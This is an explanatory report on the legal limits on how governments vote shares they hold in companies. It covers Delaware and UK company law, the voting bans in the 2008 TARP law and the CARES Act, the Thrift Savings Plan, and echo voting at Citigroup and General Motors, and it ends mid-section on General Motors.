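# Legal limits on how governments vote their shares in companies

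## How governments vote shares and what makes a limit binding

The United States government held stakes in about 40 companies by November 2026, according to Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026). Shares usually carry votes that help decide who runs a company. A state-held stake, meaning shares that a government owns directly or through a ministry, fund or agency, therefore gives political leaders influence over a business that they would not have as its regulator or customer. Legislatures, companies and governments have sometimes tried to limit this influence. A voting restriction is any rule, term or promise that limits whether or how a shareholder may vote its shares. Some restrictions would bind even a determined president or prime minister, while others last only as long as that leader finds them convenient. Proposals for public stakes in AI developers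 raise the same issue.

Counts of the American portfolio vary by date and by what they include. *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026), a tracker at the Council on Foreign Relations, listed 39 announced deals worth $27.7 billion at the end of July. The Department of Commerce had 24 of them, Defense nine, the Development Finance Corporation (the federal development bank) six and Energy two. These add up to 41, presumably because agencies shared some deals. *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (DeHaven, 2026) put the total at 40 on October 23. Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* counted 43 deals covering more than 40 companies, and the Council estimated the money involved at about $30 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！*, 2026).

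These totals probably overstate the number of companies in which the federal government can vote. The *Journal*'s count includes warrants, which are rights to obtain shares later and normally carry no vote until the holder uses them. In *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, Roytburg (2026) reported in July that some of the announced stakes, including nine in quantum computing, were closer to term sheets than to signed agreements. Roytburg also found no consolidated federal ledger of the holdings and no public securities filings for the stakes in private companies.

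### What shareholders decide

Shareholders do not run a company from day to day. Under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum; committees*, the board manages the business or directs its management, unless the law or the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. Many large companies, including Intel, are incorporated in the US state of Delaware. The board also appoints the chief executive and sets policy, as the treatise chapter *Functions And Powers Of Directors* explains. So even the largest shareholder in an AI developer could not order the staff to release a model or hold one back merely by voting its shares. It would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

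Britain gives shareholders somewhat more. Under the standard articles for public companies in *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*, the directors manage the business, but the members can pass a special resolution that directs them to take a specified action or refrain from it. (The articles are the British counterpart of the charter, and the members of such a company are its shareholders.)

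Electing directors is the shareholders' main power. The default rule in the Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders* is a plurality, meaning that the candidate with the most votes takes the seat. Where there is one candidate per seat, a single vote in favor is enough, so a large shareholder who opposes the candidate can do little more than protest unless the company has adopted a stricter rule. Opposition can change the result when a rival slate is running. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can also remove directors mid-term without cause, although they normally need cause if the board has staggered terms. A majority holder may not have to wait for a meeting, since Delaware shareholders can act by written consent unless the charter rules it out.

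A director elected with the government's votes is not the government's agent. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its company law, says directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Those duties make it hard for a director to take orders from a minister openly, but they do less to stop a director from going along with the government in the hope of being re-elected.

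Mergers and charter changes also go to shareholders. The Delaware Code's *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations* requires the directors to approve a merger agreement and declare it advisable, and then a majority of all the outstanding voting stock must adopt it. Some mergers need no shareholder vote, such as certain deals in which the surviving company issues new stock of no more than 20 percent of its existing common shares. Shareholders can block a merger that requires their vote, but they cannot force one the board opposes without first changing the board's membership.

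The required majority matters as much as the resolution's subject. Under Britain's *Companies Act 2006*, an ordinary resolution needs a simple majority and a special resolution needs at least 75 percent. In a poll, where votes are weighted by shareholding, both percentages refer to the votes cast. A shareholder who casts more than 25 percent of those votes can therefore defeat a special resolution alone. A holding large enough to defeat a resolution that needs more than a simple majority is called a blocking minority.

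### Why a small stake can matter

Many shareholders never vote, and their absence adds weight to everyone who does. Let *s* be the state's stake as a fraction of all shares, and let *t* be turnout among the other holders. The state votes all its shares and so casts *s*. The others own 1 − *s* and cast *t*(1 − *s*). The state's share of the votes cast is then

*s* / (*s* + *t*(1 − *s*)).

If a government holds 9.9 percent of a company's shares, as Washington does in Intel, and 75 percent of the other shares vote, the government casts 12.8 percent of the votes (9.9 out of about 77.5 for every 100 shares). Its side then needs only 42.7 percent of the other shareholders' votes to win a simple majority, while the opposing side needs 57.3 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other stakes at the same turnout.

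| State's stake | State's share of votes cast | Share of other holders' votes its side needs for a simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.6% | 46.5% |
| 9.9% | 12.8% | 42.7% |
| 20% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| 35% | 41.8% | 14.1% |
| 43% | 50.1% | none |

At this turnout, a state with slightly more than 20 percent of the shares can block a British special resolution, and one with 43 percent can decide ordinary votes on its own. The effect of a smaller stake is harder to judge because it depends on how the other shareholders vote. A state with 9.9 percent can decide the outcome if they split 55 to 45, but not if 95 percent of them agree. Close splits are more likely in contested board elections than on the routine business of an annual meeting.

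Where the law requires a majority of all outstanding shares, as Delaware's does for mergers, a share that nobody votes has the same effect as a vote against. With the same 9.9 percent stake and 75 percent turnout, a merger needs about 59 percent of the votes that other holders cast if the government votes for it, and 74 percent if the government doesn't vote. If the state's shares carried no vote on mergers, they would not count toward the total, and the merger would need about 67 percent. A government that promises not to vote has therefore in effect promised to oppose the merger, whatever it intended. The effect of a restriction depends on whether it stops the holder from voting or removes the vote from the share.

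### From the head of government to the ballot

The head of government (the president or prime minister who leads the executive) almost never owns the shares personally. A department, a fund or some other public body holds them instead. At Intel, the shareholder is the Department of Commerce. In a Delaware company, the stock ledger is the only evidence of who may vote, and it will list that public body. A president who wants to unseat a director at the next annual meeting therefore has to act through whoever runs the body.

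The first place to set a limit is between the head of government and whoever holds the shares. A legislature could give the voting decision to an official whom the president cannot instruct or dismiss, or it could forbid ministers to give instructions on votes. Without such a rule, a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss at will has little ground for refusing the president's instructions.

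Next the department decides how to vote, and an authorized official signs a proxy, a document that lets someone else cast the votes at the meeting. A statute, a contract with the company, or the department's own published policy may dictate the decision, but none of them physically prevents the official from marking the proxy the other way.

The proxy then goes to the inspectors of election, whom a listed Delaware company must appoint to count the votes. The inspectors determine how many votes each share carries, so if the charter gives the state's shares no vote on the matter, or fewer votes than usual, they apply that limit as they count and nobody has to sue. When they judge whether a proxy or ballot is valid, they may generally look only at the proxies and ballots, a few accompanying items and the company's regular books and records. They have no general power to decide whether a shareholder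 has broken a contract, so if the state breaks a private promise about how it will vote, its properly signed ballot will probably still count.

After that, only a court can change the result. Any stockholder or director can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in company disputes, to rule on whether an election of directors was valid. For other votes, a stockholder or the company itself can ask. A federal agency may have defenses that an ordinary shareholder lacks, so this procedure might not work against the federal government.

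### Four sources of a limit

The most obvious source of a limit is a statute. The legislature can forbid a public body to vote its shares, prescribe how it votes, or give the decision to someone else. The same statute is a weaker restraint in a parliamentary system than in the United States. A prime minister with a reliable majority can often get it repealed, given some time, while an American president cannot repeal it alone.

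The limit can also be part of the shares. The Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* lets a company issue stock with full, limited or no voting powers. Those powers may depend on outside facts, including an event or someone else's decision, if the charter or the resolution creating the stock states how. A company could sell a government shares that carry votes only on a merger, or that lose their votes above a certain holding. If the charter already authorizes it, the board can set such terms when it issues the shares, without asking shareholders for further approval. Changing the terms later normally takes a charter amendment, which a government with a small stake cannot pass by itself. A government that holds most of the votes can elect a friendly board and then approve the change, so charter limits offer the least protection in companies the state already controls.

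Contracts are more flexible. Delaware's code expressly recognizes written agreements between two or more stockholders on how they will vote, as well as voting trusts, in which a shareholder transfers stock to a trustee who votes it for an agreed period. A government that uses a trust gives up the vote, whereas under an ordinary agreement it still casts the vote and must keep its promise. A government can also make its promise directly to the company, as the US government did when it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The main weakness of a contract is that the parties can agree to change or cancel it, and a company that depends on the state for subsidies, orders or licenses may find it hard to refuse such a request. A contract also does not automatically bind the next holder of the shares, so the limit may lapse if one agency transfers them to another.

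The last source is declared policy, such as a minister telling parliament that the state will be a passive investor, or an agency publishing guidelines on how it votes. Such statements can shape what officials do for years, particularly where a reversal would embarrass the government or frighten investors. But the body that issued the policy can usually withdraw it at will. Similarly, a state that appoints a proxy to vote on its behalf may be able to revoke the appointment. Under Delaware law, a proxy is irrevocable only if it says so and the person who holds it has a sufficient interest of their own in the stock or the company.

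### Testing whether a limit binds

Knowing the source of a limit gives a first guess at its strength. Judging it properly takes four questions.

How binding a limit is depends partly on who can change it. If the executive can change it alone, the limit lasts only as long as the executive chooses to keep it. If a change needs the consent of a legislature, other shareholders or the company, the limit's strength depends largely on how independent they are of the executive.

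A rule that the government has no power to repeal can still leave it discretion over the important decisions. The Intel agreement, for example, is described as covering "most" votes, so its effect depends largely on which votes it leaves out. Vague exceptions for national security or the public interest create the same problem, since the official who casts the vote will often be the first to interpret them.

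Whether a limit is binding depends partly on who can enforce it. A contract normally gives a claim only to those who signed it, and the company may decide that suing its own government would hurt its business. Other shareholders might be more willing to sue but have no standing. If the limit is in a statute, it can be hard to find anyone with standing to sue.

How well a limit binds the government also depends on the remedy. A court order before the meeting can stop the state from voting its shares or require it to vote a certain way. A ruling after the meeting can set aside an election of directors, but by then the new directors may have dismissed the chief executive. Damages would compensate the company for a loss but leave the government's candidate on the board.

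Under this test, a restriction is binding if the government cannot lift it alone and someone outside the government can enforce it. "Government" here means the executive, so a statute that only the legislature can repeal meets the first condition. A restriction is discretionary if the government set it for itself and can drop it without anyone's consent. Quite a few real restrictions are neither. For example, a statute may forbid an agency to vote its shares but give no outsider a right to complain if the agency votes anyway. The president cannot lawfully cancel that rule, but a court might refuse to hear a case about its breach.

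## Laws that forbid the government to vote

A law that takes away the government's vote is potentially the strongest voting restriction available in the United States, because a president cannot repeal a statute alone. Congress has passed at least three such laws. The oldest dates from 1986 and covers the retirement savings of federal employees, while the other two were part of the rescue packages of 2008 and 2020. All three remain law, but each applies only to shares acquired in a particular way, and none covers the stakes that the federal government has taken in Intel and other companies since 2025.

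### Stock from warrants in 2008

During the financial crisis, Congress allowed the Treasury to buy "troubled assets" from banks and other financial institutions, under a program that became known as TARP. To let taxpayers share in any recovery, Section 113(d) of the U.S. Congress's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* required the Treasury to obtain a warrant from each institution whose assets it bought, with exceptions for small purchases and some special cases. If the institution's securities traded on a national exchange, the Treasury Secretary had to choose a warrant for either "nonvoting common stock or preferred stock" or "voting stock with respect to which, the Secretary agrees not to exercise voting power".

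Non-voting stock has no vote, whoever owns it. If the Secretary instead holds voting stock and promises not to vote it, the stock keeps its vote, which a later buyer could presumably use. The wording leaves unclear whether "nonvoting" describes the preferred stock as well as the common. Preferred stock ranks ahead of common stock for dividends and usually carries few voting rights, but its holders can have a vote on matters that affect them.

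A company whose charter does not authorize non-voting shares may need a shareholder vote to create them. Congress anticipated this problem in the Act, which required each institution to guarantee that it had enough authorized non-voting stock to honor its warrant. If an institution did not have enough and its shareholders would not approve more, the Treasury could instead take senior debt (a loan with an early claim on repayment) of equivalent value.

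The larger problem was that the Act didn't restrict votes on the stock the Treasury bought. Section 113(d) covered only the shares it could acquire through the warrant, which came on top of the purchase. For the purchased assets, section 106(a) allowed the Secretary to exercise at any time "any rights received in connection with troubled assets", which included votes if the asset was common stock. If the Treasury had bought 100 voting shares in a listed bank and received a warrant for 15 more, it could have voted the 100 and been barred from voting only the 15. Congress probably didn't have such purchases in mind, since the original plan was to take bad mortgage assets off the banks' books. But the Treasury did end up with common stock in Citigroup and General Motors, and its own agreements and policies limited how it voted those shares.

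The Act also set no limit on how the Treasury voted any stock it obtained from institutions without listed securities. These institutions had to give the Treasury either a warrant for common or preferred stock or a senior debt instrument.

The Treasury also had plenty of influence that did not depend on votes. Section 111 required the Secretary to set standards for executive pay and corporate governance at every institution that took TARP money, for as long as it owed an obligation under the program. An institution that received $500 million or more could not pay ordinary bonuses to its five senior executives or to at least the next 20 highest-paid employees. Each institution also had to hold an annual advisory shareholder vote on executive pay.

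The 2008 Act's limit on voting shares has almost no bearing on new stakes, because Congress later barred the Treasury from using the Act to take on obligations for any program that began on or after June 25, 2010. Share purchases under newer programs must be funded another way, so the limit does not apply to them.

### A flat ban in 2020

Congress wrote a much simpler rule into section 4003 of the CARES Act, its main response to the economic effects of the coronavirus pandemic. The rule forbids the Treasury Secretary to "exercise voting power" over any common stock that the Treasury acquires under the section. The section, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, originally let the Treasury provide up to $500 billion in loans, guarantees and other investments. Of this, $46 billion was for airlines, related businesses and companies critical to national security, and nearly all the rest was for Federal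 Reserve lending programs. A listed company that borrowed from the $46 billion had to give the Treasury a warrant or an equity interest.

This rule avoids the main faults of the 2008 version. It covers common stock whether the Treasury got it through a warrant or directly, and whether or not the company is listed. It does not rely on a promise to the company, so the company cannot release the Treasury from it. The definition of "Secretary" includes anyone the Secretary designates, so delegating the vote would not get around the ban. Congress did not let the Secretary waive the voting ban, although the section allowed waivers of the limits on borrowers' dividends, share buybacks and executive pay in some Federal Reserve programs. The Secretary could waive those limits if this was necessary to protect the government's interests, and then had to be available to testify to Congress about the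 reasons.

The ban is narrow, however. It mentions only common stock, so it would not stop the Treasury from using any votes attached to preferred stock. It also covers only stock acquired under section 4003. Airlines received separate payroll aid under another part of the same Act, and the U.S. Code provision on the government's compensation for that aid allows the Treasury to take warrants, options, preferred stock and other instruments without setting any rule on voting. An airline that used both kinds of aid could therefore have given the Treasury two sets of warrants, with the ban applying to the stock from only one of them.

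As in 2008, Congress attached conditions to the money while keeping the Treasury out of shareholder votes. Until a year after its loan ended, a company that borrowed directly from the $46 billion could not pay dividends on its common stock, or buy back its listed shares unless an existing contract required it. Until September 30, 2020, it also had to keep its workforce at the March level as far as practicable, and could not cut it by more than 10 percent. These conditions interfered with a company's business more than most shareholder votes do, but they were made public in advance and applied to every borrower of the same kind. A voting stake lets an official decide what to demand of each company separately, long after the legislature has approved the money.

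In December 2020 Congress cut the amounts available under section 4003 to $0, effective the following month. The ban remains in the Code and still covers any common stock that the Treasury acquired under the section. Like the 2008 rule, though, it applies only to shares acquired with one source of money, which is no longer available. The government can vote shares it obtains under a different law, unless that law or the deal provides otherwise.

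### Who votes the federal employees' shares

The third statute, in continuous use for decades, governs the Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement savings program for civilian federal employees and the armed forces. The plan holds more than $1 trillion in about 7.3 million accounts, and much of the money is in funds that track stock market indexes. Under section 8438(f) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, no government agency, including the Federal Retirement Thrift Investment Board (FRTIB), which oversees the plan, may "exercise voting rights associated with the ownership of securities" by the plan's fund. The same ban applies to the plan's executive director and to current and former federal employees and members of Congress. The Code's notes record no change to this wording since 1986, except to the subsection's letter.

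The government holds these shares for its employees' benefit, so they are not an ordinary state-held stake. The plan is still the closest thing the United States has to a federal body that invests across the whole stock market and never votes. At Intel, the Department of Commerce votes its own stake under an agreement with the company, but no federal official may vote the Intel shares that the plan holds through its index funds.

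Section 8438(f) bars the government from voting but doesn't appoint anyone to vote instead. In practice, the plan's outside investment managers, BlackRock and State Street, vote the shares under their own policies. The plan's chief investment officer reports on this to the Board every quarter. According to FRTIB's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Board Members* (2026), the July report covered audits by Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on voting. The audits found no exceptions to the two managers' policies in the first quarter. They check whether each manager followed its own policies but don't give the Board a say in what those policies should be.

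The Board picks the managers by open competition. In May 2019 it invited bids for two managers, each on a two-year contract with four two-year options (FRTIB, *Releases a Request for Proposal for Fund Managers*, 2019). BlackRock, which had worked for the plan since 1988, won the first contract early in 2020. State Street won the second that October (FRTIB, *Awards the Second of Two Fund Manager Contracts*, 2020). Federal News Network reported that BlackRock would manage 90 percent of the main fund of large American companies and 80 percent of the other three index funds. The Board hired a second manager partly to take over everything if the first became unable to do its job.

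Federal law limits the president's control over this money in several ways. The president appoints the Board's five members with the Senate's consent, but must first consider recommendations from congressional leaders for two of them. Under the U.S. Code, members serve four-year terms and must act solely in the interest of the plan's participants. They may not order the executive director to buy or sell a specific asset, and the stock funds must follow broad indexes. The Board appoints the director, who is responsible for investing and managing the fund, and can remove the director only for good cause and with the votes of four members. The section that creates the Board contains no similar protection for its members.

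A president would therefore find it hard to use the plan's shares against a particular company. A sympathetic Board could hint to BlackRock and State Street that the next contract option depended on their votes. That would be slow and risky, and if the hints amounted to voting instructions, they would probably violate section 8438(f). The arrangement works well largely because the managers vote for many other clients and have a reputation to protect. It would be weaker if the government set up its own manager or hired one with no other large client.

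### The dispute over the managers' votes

In 2025 and 2026, critics of this model mainly objected that it gives private firms too much power. In November 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the *Stop TSP ESG Act* (2025), which would add "a qualified professional asset manager" to the list of those who may not vote. In *Sen. Cruz Introduces Bill to Stop Abuse of Federal Retirement Funds*, the senator's office accused BlackRock and State Street of using the plan's shares to promote environmental, social and diversity policies. The bill goes much further than that complaint, because it would cover all the voting that the managers do for the plan, including on mergers and directors, as Ballotpedia's *Senator proposes limits on proxy voting in federal retirement plan* (2025) noted.

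The Code's definition of a qualified manager includes banks, insurers and registered investment advisers above fairly low size thresholds, so replacing BlackRock with another large firm would not restore the vote. The list also includes the government and the employees, which would leave nobody obvious to vote the shares. An earlier *Stop TSP ESG Act* proposed the same wording in the previous Congress. The Senate referred the new version to its committee on homeland security and governmental affairs. According to the FRTIB minutes, none of the major bills the House passed just before its summer recess in late July 2026 contained anything directly about the plan.

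In December 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance that made it easier for advisers to stop voting. An adviser and its client may agree that the adviser will not vote, will always abstain or will vote only on certain matters. Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, reported that the adviser must disclose the arrangement fully and the client must give informed consent. Advisers may also use echo voting (the SEC calls it mirror voting), in which they split their votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders.

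It is uncertain how much of this the Thrift Savings Plan could use. The guidance concerns firms that the Investment Advisers Act regulates, and the plan's two contractors are trust companies, which that Act may treat differently. If the Board negotiated a contract that required its managers to vote in a certain way, it would also arguably be exercising the voting rights that section 8438(f) denies it. A contract under which the managers stopped voting looks safer, although agreeing to it would also be a decision by the Board about votes.

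### Shares that nobody votes

The three statutes and Cruz's bill largely leave open what happens to a company when a big shareholder never votes. In decisions that depend on the votes cast, such as most elections of directors, the other shareholders decide among themselves. Mergers in Delaware are harder to approve because they need a majority of all shares that carry a vote, including those not voted. If the government holds 9.9 percent and the holders of the other shares vote 75 percent of them, a merger needs 74 percent of the votes cast if the government's shares carry a vote and 67 percent if they don't. That gap is small, but it grows quickly with the stake.

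Let *s* again be the state's stake and *t* the turnout among the other holders. If the state's shares count as voting stock but nobody votes them, a merger needs more than

0.5 / (*t*(1 − *s*))

of the votes that the others cast. If the state holds non-voting stock, the shares drop out of the total and the requirement is 0.5 / *t*, however large the stake is. The table shows larger stakes at the same turnout.

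| State's stake | Support a merger needs if the state may not vote its shares | Support it needs if the state's shares have no vote |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 67% |
| 30% | 95% | 67% |
| 35% | impossible | 67% |

At this turnout, a government with a third of the shares would block every merger that needs a shareholder vote by obeying a ban on voting. With half the shares, it would do so even if everybody else voted in favor. The CARES Act has this problem on its face, because it bars the Secretary from voting the shares but does not make them non-voting stock. A court might decide that shares whose holder may not vote do not count toward the total, but a company would not want to depend on that ruling during a takeover. The flaw hardly matters for the small stakes that the Treasury expected to get from warrants. A legislature that planned to take a large stake would do better to require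 non-voting stock.

Meetings also need a quorum, a minimum number of shares present in person or by proxy. Shares count toward it if their holder abstains, but not if the holder stays away. Almazora reported that the SEC cited a working paper's estimate that about 3 percent of meetings would lack a quorum if index funds sat out. A government with a very large stake could likewise leave a single company's meeting without a quorum. It could avoid this by attending and abstaining, but a statute that forbids it to "exercise voting power" should state that this is allowed.

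Barring a government from voting its shares also gives every other shareholder a larger proportion of the votes. If a government owns half of a company and cannot vote, a founder with slightly more than a quarter of all the shares has a majority of the remaining votes and could choose the whole board in an ordinary election. The legislature might want this result if its only aim is to keep politicians out. But the ban affects who controls the company, and where there is one dominant private shareholder, it can matter more than the decision to take a stake.

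### Votes that come back on sale

Non-voting stock can cost taxpayers money, because a buyer may pay less for a share that will never carry a vote. In 2008, when funds owned by foreign governments were buying into American banks, *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Corporate Governance*, by the law professors Ronald Gilson and Curtis Milhaupt, proposed a rule that would avoid this problem. A share in an American company would lose its vote when a foreign state acquired it and regain the vote when the state sold it to a private owner.

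The rule is attractive because it separates investors by motive. A state that wants only a financial return gives up little, since it can sell the shares at the price of ordinary voting stock. A state that wants to influence the company loses its main formal way to do so and may decide not to invest. Nobody has to prove what the state intended, which is difficult because almost any vote has a plausible business reason.

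This reasoning doesn't require the state to be foreign, so a legislature could apply the same rule to its own government. A Delaware company could also adopt the rule without new legislation, because its charter can make a share's votes depend on outside facts, such as ownership by a public body. The limit would then apply when votes are counted, unlike the promise in the 2008 Act.

One objection is that a large shareholder's influence doesn't come only from its votes. Managers will listen to a shareholder that could depress the share price by selling, and they have even more reason to listen if it also regulates them or buys their products. The rule therefore restrains a company's own government less than a foreign one, which usually has fewer other ways to pressure an American company.

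The rule would also stop a state from voting when it had good reasons to. A public fund might want to oppose excessive pay or remove a failing board, as any other investor would, and incompetent managers would benefit if it could not. The harm would depend on the other owners, and is probably small in a company with several large and active institutional investors.

Selling is the most troublesome part when the holder is a government that wants control. It could sell its shares to a friendly investor, who could then vote them. A rule that restores the votes only after a sale on the open market, or caps how much of the stake any one buyer can take, would make this harder. But it might also lower the price of the shares, which would undo some of the advantage over ordinary non-voting stock. A legislature would also have to define state ownership carefully, or a government could put the shares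 in a nominally private company that it controlled.

### Bills on new federal stakes

A general statute could close the gap in the 2008 and 2020 laws by authorizing federal stakes and fixing their voting terms, whatever the source of the money. Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren sought something like the authorization in 2022, during the debate on the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing. Their amendment would have required subsidized companies to give the government warrants, equity or senior debt, but it failed (DeHaven, 2026, *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

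The portfolio has since grown without such a statute. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce Departments to plan a national investment fund. DeHaven, a critic of federal ownership at the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that the administration had instead acquired stakes deal by deal to avoid a formal structure in which Congress would set funding rules and guardrails. He reported that by June 2026 some Republicans in Congress had moved to put equity stakes into statute, but he described no voting terms in their proposals. Such a bill could make restraint harder, since it would give the stakes a firmer legal basis and might leave the executive in control of the votes.

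The same month, Sanders announced a bill that would instead give the government voting shares in large AI companies and seats on their boards. DeHaven wanted Congress to unwind the government's existing stakes and prohibit the executive branch from taking any stake in private companies, but thought the odds of that were "not great".

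## Echo voting, in which the state copies other shareholders

A government can also keep its votes but cast them in the same proportions as the other shareholders, which is called echo voting. The US Treasury agreed to do this on most matters at Citigroup in 2009, and the rescue of General Motors that year used a version of it. Echo voting cannot change the result of a simple-majority vote, but it gives every other shareholder's votes more weight, which matters a great deal if one of them is already powerful.

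### Why the result stays the same

Suppose the state owns 10 million of a company's 100 million shares. The other holders cast 36 million votes for a resolution and 24 million against, a split of 60 to 40. The state then casts 6 million votes for and 4 million against. The total is 42 million to 28 million, which is still 60 to 40.

This works for any numbers. Let *F* and *A* be the other holders' votes for and against, and let *S* be the state's votes. The state adds *S* × *F*/(*F* + *A*) to one side and *S* × *A*/(*F* + *A*) to the other, so the totals become

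*F* × (1 + *S*/(*F* + *A*)) and *A* × (1 + *S*/(*F* + *A*)).

Echo voting multiplies the votes on both sides by the same factor, so the side that was ahead stays ahead, however large the state's stake is. The percentage in favor doesn't change either. The same result therefore holds for a British special resolution, which needs 75 percent of the vote, and for an election with rival slates, where every candidate's total grows by the same factor.

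To copy the other shareholders, the state needs their final vote count. Shareholders can usually change their votes until the meeting, so the state has to vote last or sign a proxy that sets out the formula. The rule also doesn't determine how the state should vote if nobody else does.

### What a founder gains

Let *b* be the fraction of all shares that a private holder owns, and *s* the state's fraction. If everyone votes, the private holder casts *b*/(1 − *s*) of the votes that the state copies. The state's own votes then add *s* × *b*/(1 − *s*) to that holder's side, which brings its effective weight to

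*b* + *s* × *b*/(1 − *s*) = *b*/(1 − *s*).

A founder with 20 percent of the shares therefore effectively controls 22.2 percent of the vote if the state echoes with a 10 percent stake, and 40 percent if it echoes with a 50 percent stake. The founder's share of the vote is even higher when some of the other private shareholders don't vote.

| State's stake | Weight of a founder with 20% if everyone votes | Weight if 75% of the other private shares vote |
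|---|---|---|
| none | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 22.2% | 27.6% |
| 20% | 25.0% | 30.8% |
| 35% | 30.8% | 37.2% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 47.1% |

If the state holds a fraction *s* of the shares and echoes the other shareholders, a private holder with more than (1 − *s*)/2 of the shares controls ordinary votes, even at full turnout. In October 2009 the law professor Edward Rock put the Treasury's stake in the insurer AIG at 77.9 percent. If the Treasury had echoed the other shareholders on every vote, an investor with slightly more than 11 percent of AIG's shares could have chosen the board.

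Echo voting can leave a founder with more voting power than before the state invested, depending on where the state's shares came from. Suppose a founder owns 40 million of a company's 100 million shares, and the company issues 100 million new ones to the state. The founder's stake falls from 40 to 20 percent, and echo voting restores the founder's effective share of the vote to 40 percent. But if the state instead buys half of the existing shares from outside investors, a founder who had 20 percent of the votes ends up with the equivalent of 40 percent without buying any more shares.

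### Quorums, abstentions and absolute majorities

Echo voting has an advantage over a ban on voting when a meeting needs a quorum, because the state's shares count toward it. But a large state stake can make a quorum too easy to reach. At General Motors, a quorum is a majority of the outstanding shares (*Definitive Proxy Statement*, 2011). A state with half the shares of such a company would nearly make up the quorum alone, and private holders with a few percent could then decide for everyone.

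An echo-voting rule that ignores abstentions can change the result. In some votes, including most at General Motors other than director elections, a resolution needs a majority of the shares present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Suppose the other holders cast 49 million votes for and 41 million against, while 10 million abstain. The resolution fails with 49 percent. If a state with 25 million shares copies only the votes for and against, it adds 13.6 million votes in favor, and the resolution passes with 50.1 percent. To be neutral, the state must also abstain with 10 percent of its shares.

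The proof fails for decisions that require a majority of all outstanding shares, such as mergers in Delaware. If *t* is turnout among the other holders, a merger needs more than

0.5 / (*s* + *t*(1 − *s*))

of the votes they cast. With a state stake of 9.9 percent and 75 percent turnout, that is 64.5 percent, compared with 67 percent for non-voting stock and 74 percent for unused votes. A merger with 65 percent support would therefore pass only because the state echoed. The state votes all its shares while other holders leave a quarter of theirs unvoted, and this extra turnout helps whichever side needs an absolute majority. The state could cancel the effect by leaving a quarter of its own shares unvoted as well, though neither of the 2009 agreements required this.

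### Citigroup

The Treasury received about 7.7 billion Citigroup common shares in July 2009 in exchange for $25 billion of preferred stock, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public Offering of Citigroup Common Stock* (2010). This was about 27 percent of the company and made the Treasury its largest shareholder. Under the *Exchange Agreement dated June 9, 2009*, which it had signed with Citigroup, the Treasury had to attend every shareholder meeting and echo the other holders' votes, including their abstentions. It remained free to vote as it liked on six "Designated Matters":

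- the election and removal of directors;
- mergers and similar deals that need shareholders' approval;
- a sale of all or substantially all of the company's assets;
- its dissolution;
- any issue of securities on which common shareholders vote;
- any change to the charter or bylaws on which they vote.

These exceptions covered nearly every vote that decides who controls a company. A Treasury Secretary who wanted to unseat Citigroup's directors could have voted the government's full 27 percent stake against them without breaking the agreement. The duty to echo mainly protected the bank from government pressure over pay, auditors and shareholders' own proposals. In line with the 2008 bailout law, the Treasury could not have voted any shares it obtained by exercising its warrant.

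The agreement also let Citigroup enforce the rule without waiting for a court. The Treasury appointed the bank's chief executive, chairman and general counsel as its proxies, with power to cast the echoed votes if the Treasury failed to do so. The Treasury could not revoke the appointment while the agreement lasted.

These terms applied at only one annual meeting, in April 2010, because the Treasury put its last 2.4 billion shares up for sale that December. *How Did Treasury Vote Its Citigroup Shares?* (Marron, 2010) lists the votes it cast. The Treasury used its own judgment on three items and supported management on each, backing all 15 nominees for the board, a $1.7 billion award of stock to employees in place of cash bonuses, and a reverse stock split. It echoed the other shareholders' votes on the remaining ten items, which included the choice of auditor, executive pay, more shares for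 a stock incentive plan, six shareholder proposals, and a plan to protect the value of the bank's $46 billion in deferred tax assets.

The Treasury explained that it should not use its power as a shareholder to promote public policy, which Congress and the regulators should settle for all companies. It kept to this even where its opinion was known. Somerville reported in *Treasury votes for Citigroup reverse share split* that the department had proposed a law to give shareholders an advisory vote on executive pay, yet it echoed the other shareholders when Citigroup held such a vote. Marron wondered what the Treasury thought of the tax plan. Echoing was convenient on that vote because the department includes the Internal Revenue Service, and any opinion it expressed would have looked like a conflict of interest.

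But the line between the two groups of votes was not always clear. The employee stock award and the extra shares for the incentive plan both arguably involved issuing securities, yet the Treasury voted freely on one and echoed on the other. The agreement did not prevent it from echoing on a designated matter if it preferred to stay out, so it had some discretion over when to use its own judgment.

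One of the ten echoed votes drew a public complaint. Religious investors had asked Citigroup to report on how it handled the collateral for its derivatives trades, and about 30 percent of the votes supported their proposal in the preliminary count. In the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility's *Religious Shareholders See Big Boost for Derivatives Disclosure in Proxy Resolution Vote* (2010), the investors criticized the government for not voting all its shares for the proposal. One of them argued that if taxpayers own large parts of banks, they should be as active as other shareholders.

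They had a point about the arithmetic. If the other holders split 30 percent for and 70 percent against, and the Treasury had cast all its votes in favor, the proposal would have won a majority of the votes cast unless more than about 92 percent of the other shares voted. If 75 percent of them voted, it would have had 53 percent. These figures are also the best argument for echoing, because a single department would have overturned a decision that the other voters supported by more than two to one.

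### General Motors

The Treasury's position at General Motors was much stronger. General Motors' *Stockholders Agreement* (2009), dated July 10, bound the company and its three main shareholders. The Treasury held 304.1 million common shares (about 61 percent), a company for the Canadian governments held 58.4 million (about 12 percent), and a trust that pays for the health care of retired United Auto Workers members held 87.5 million (17.5 percent).

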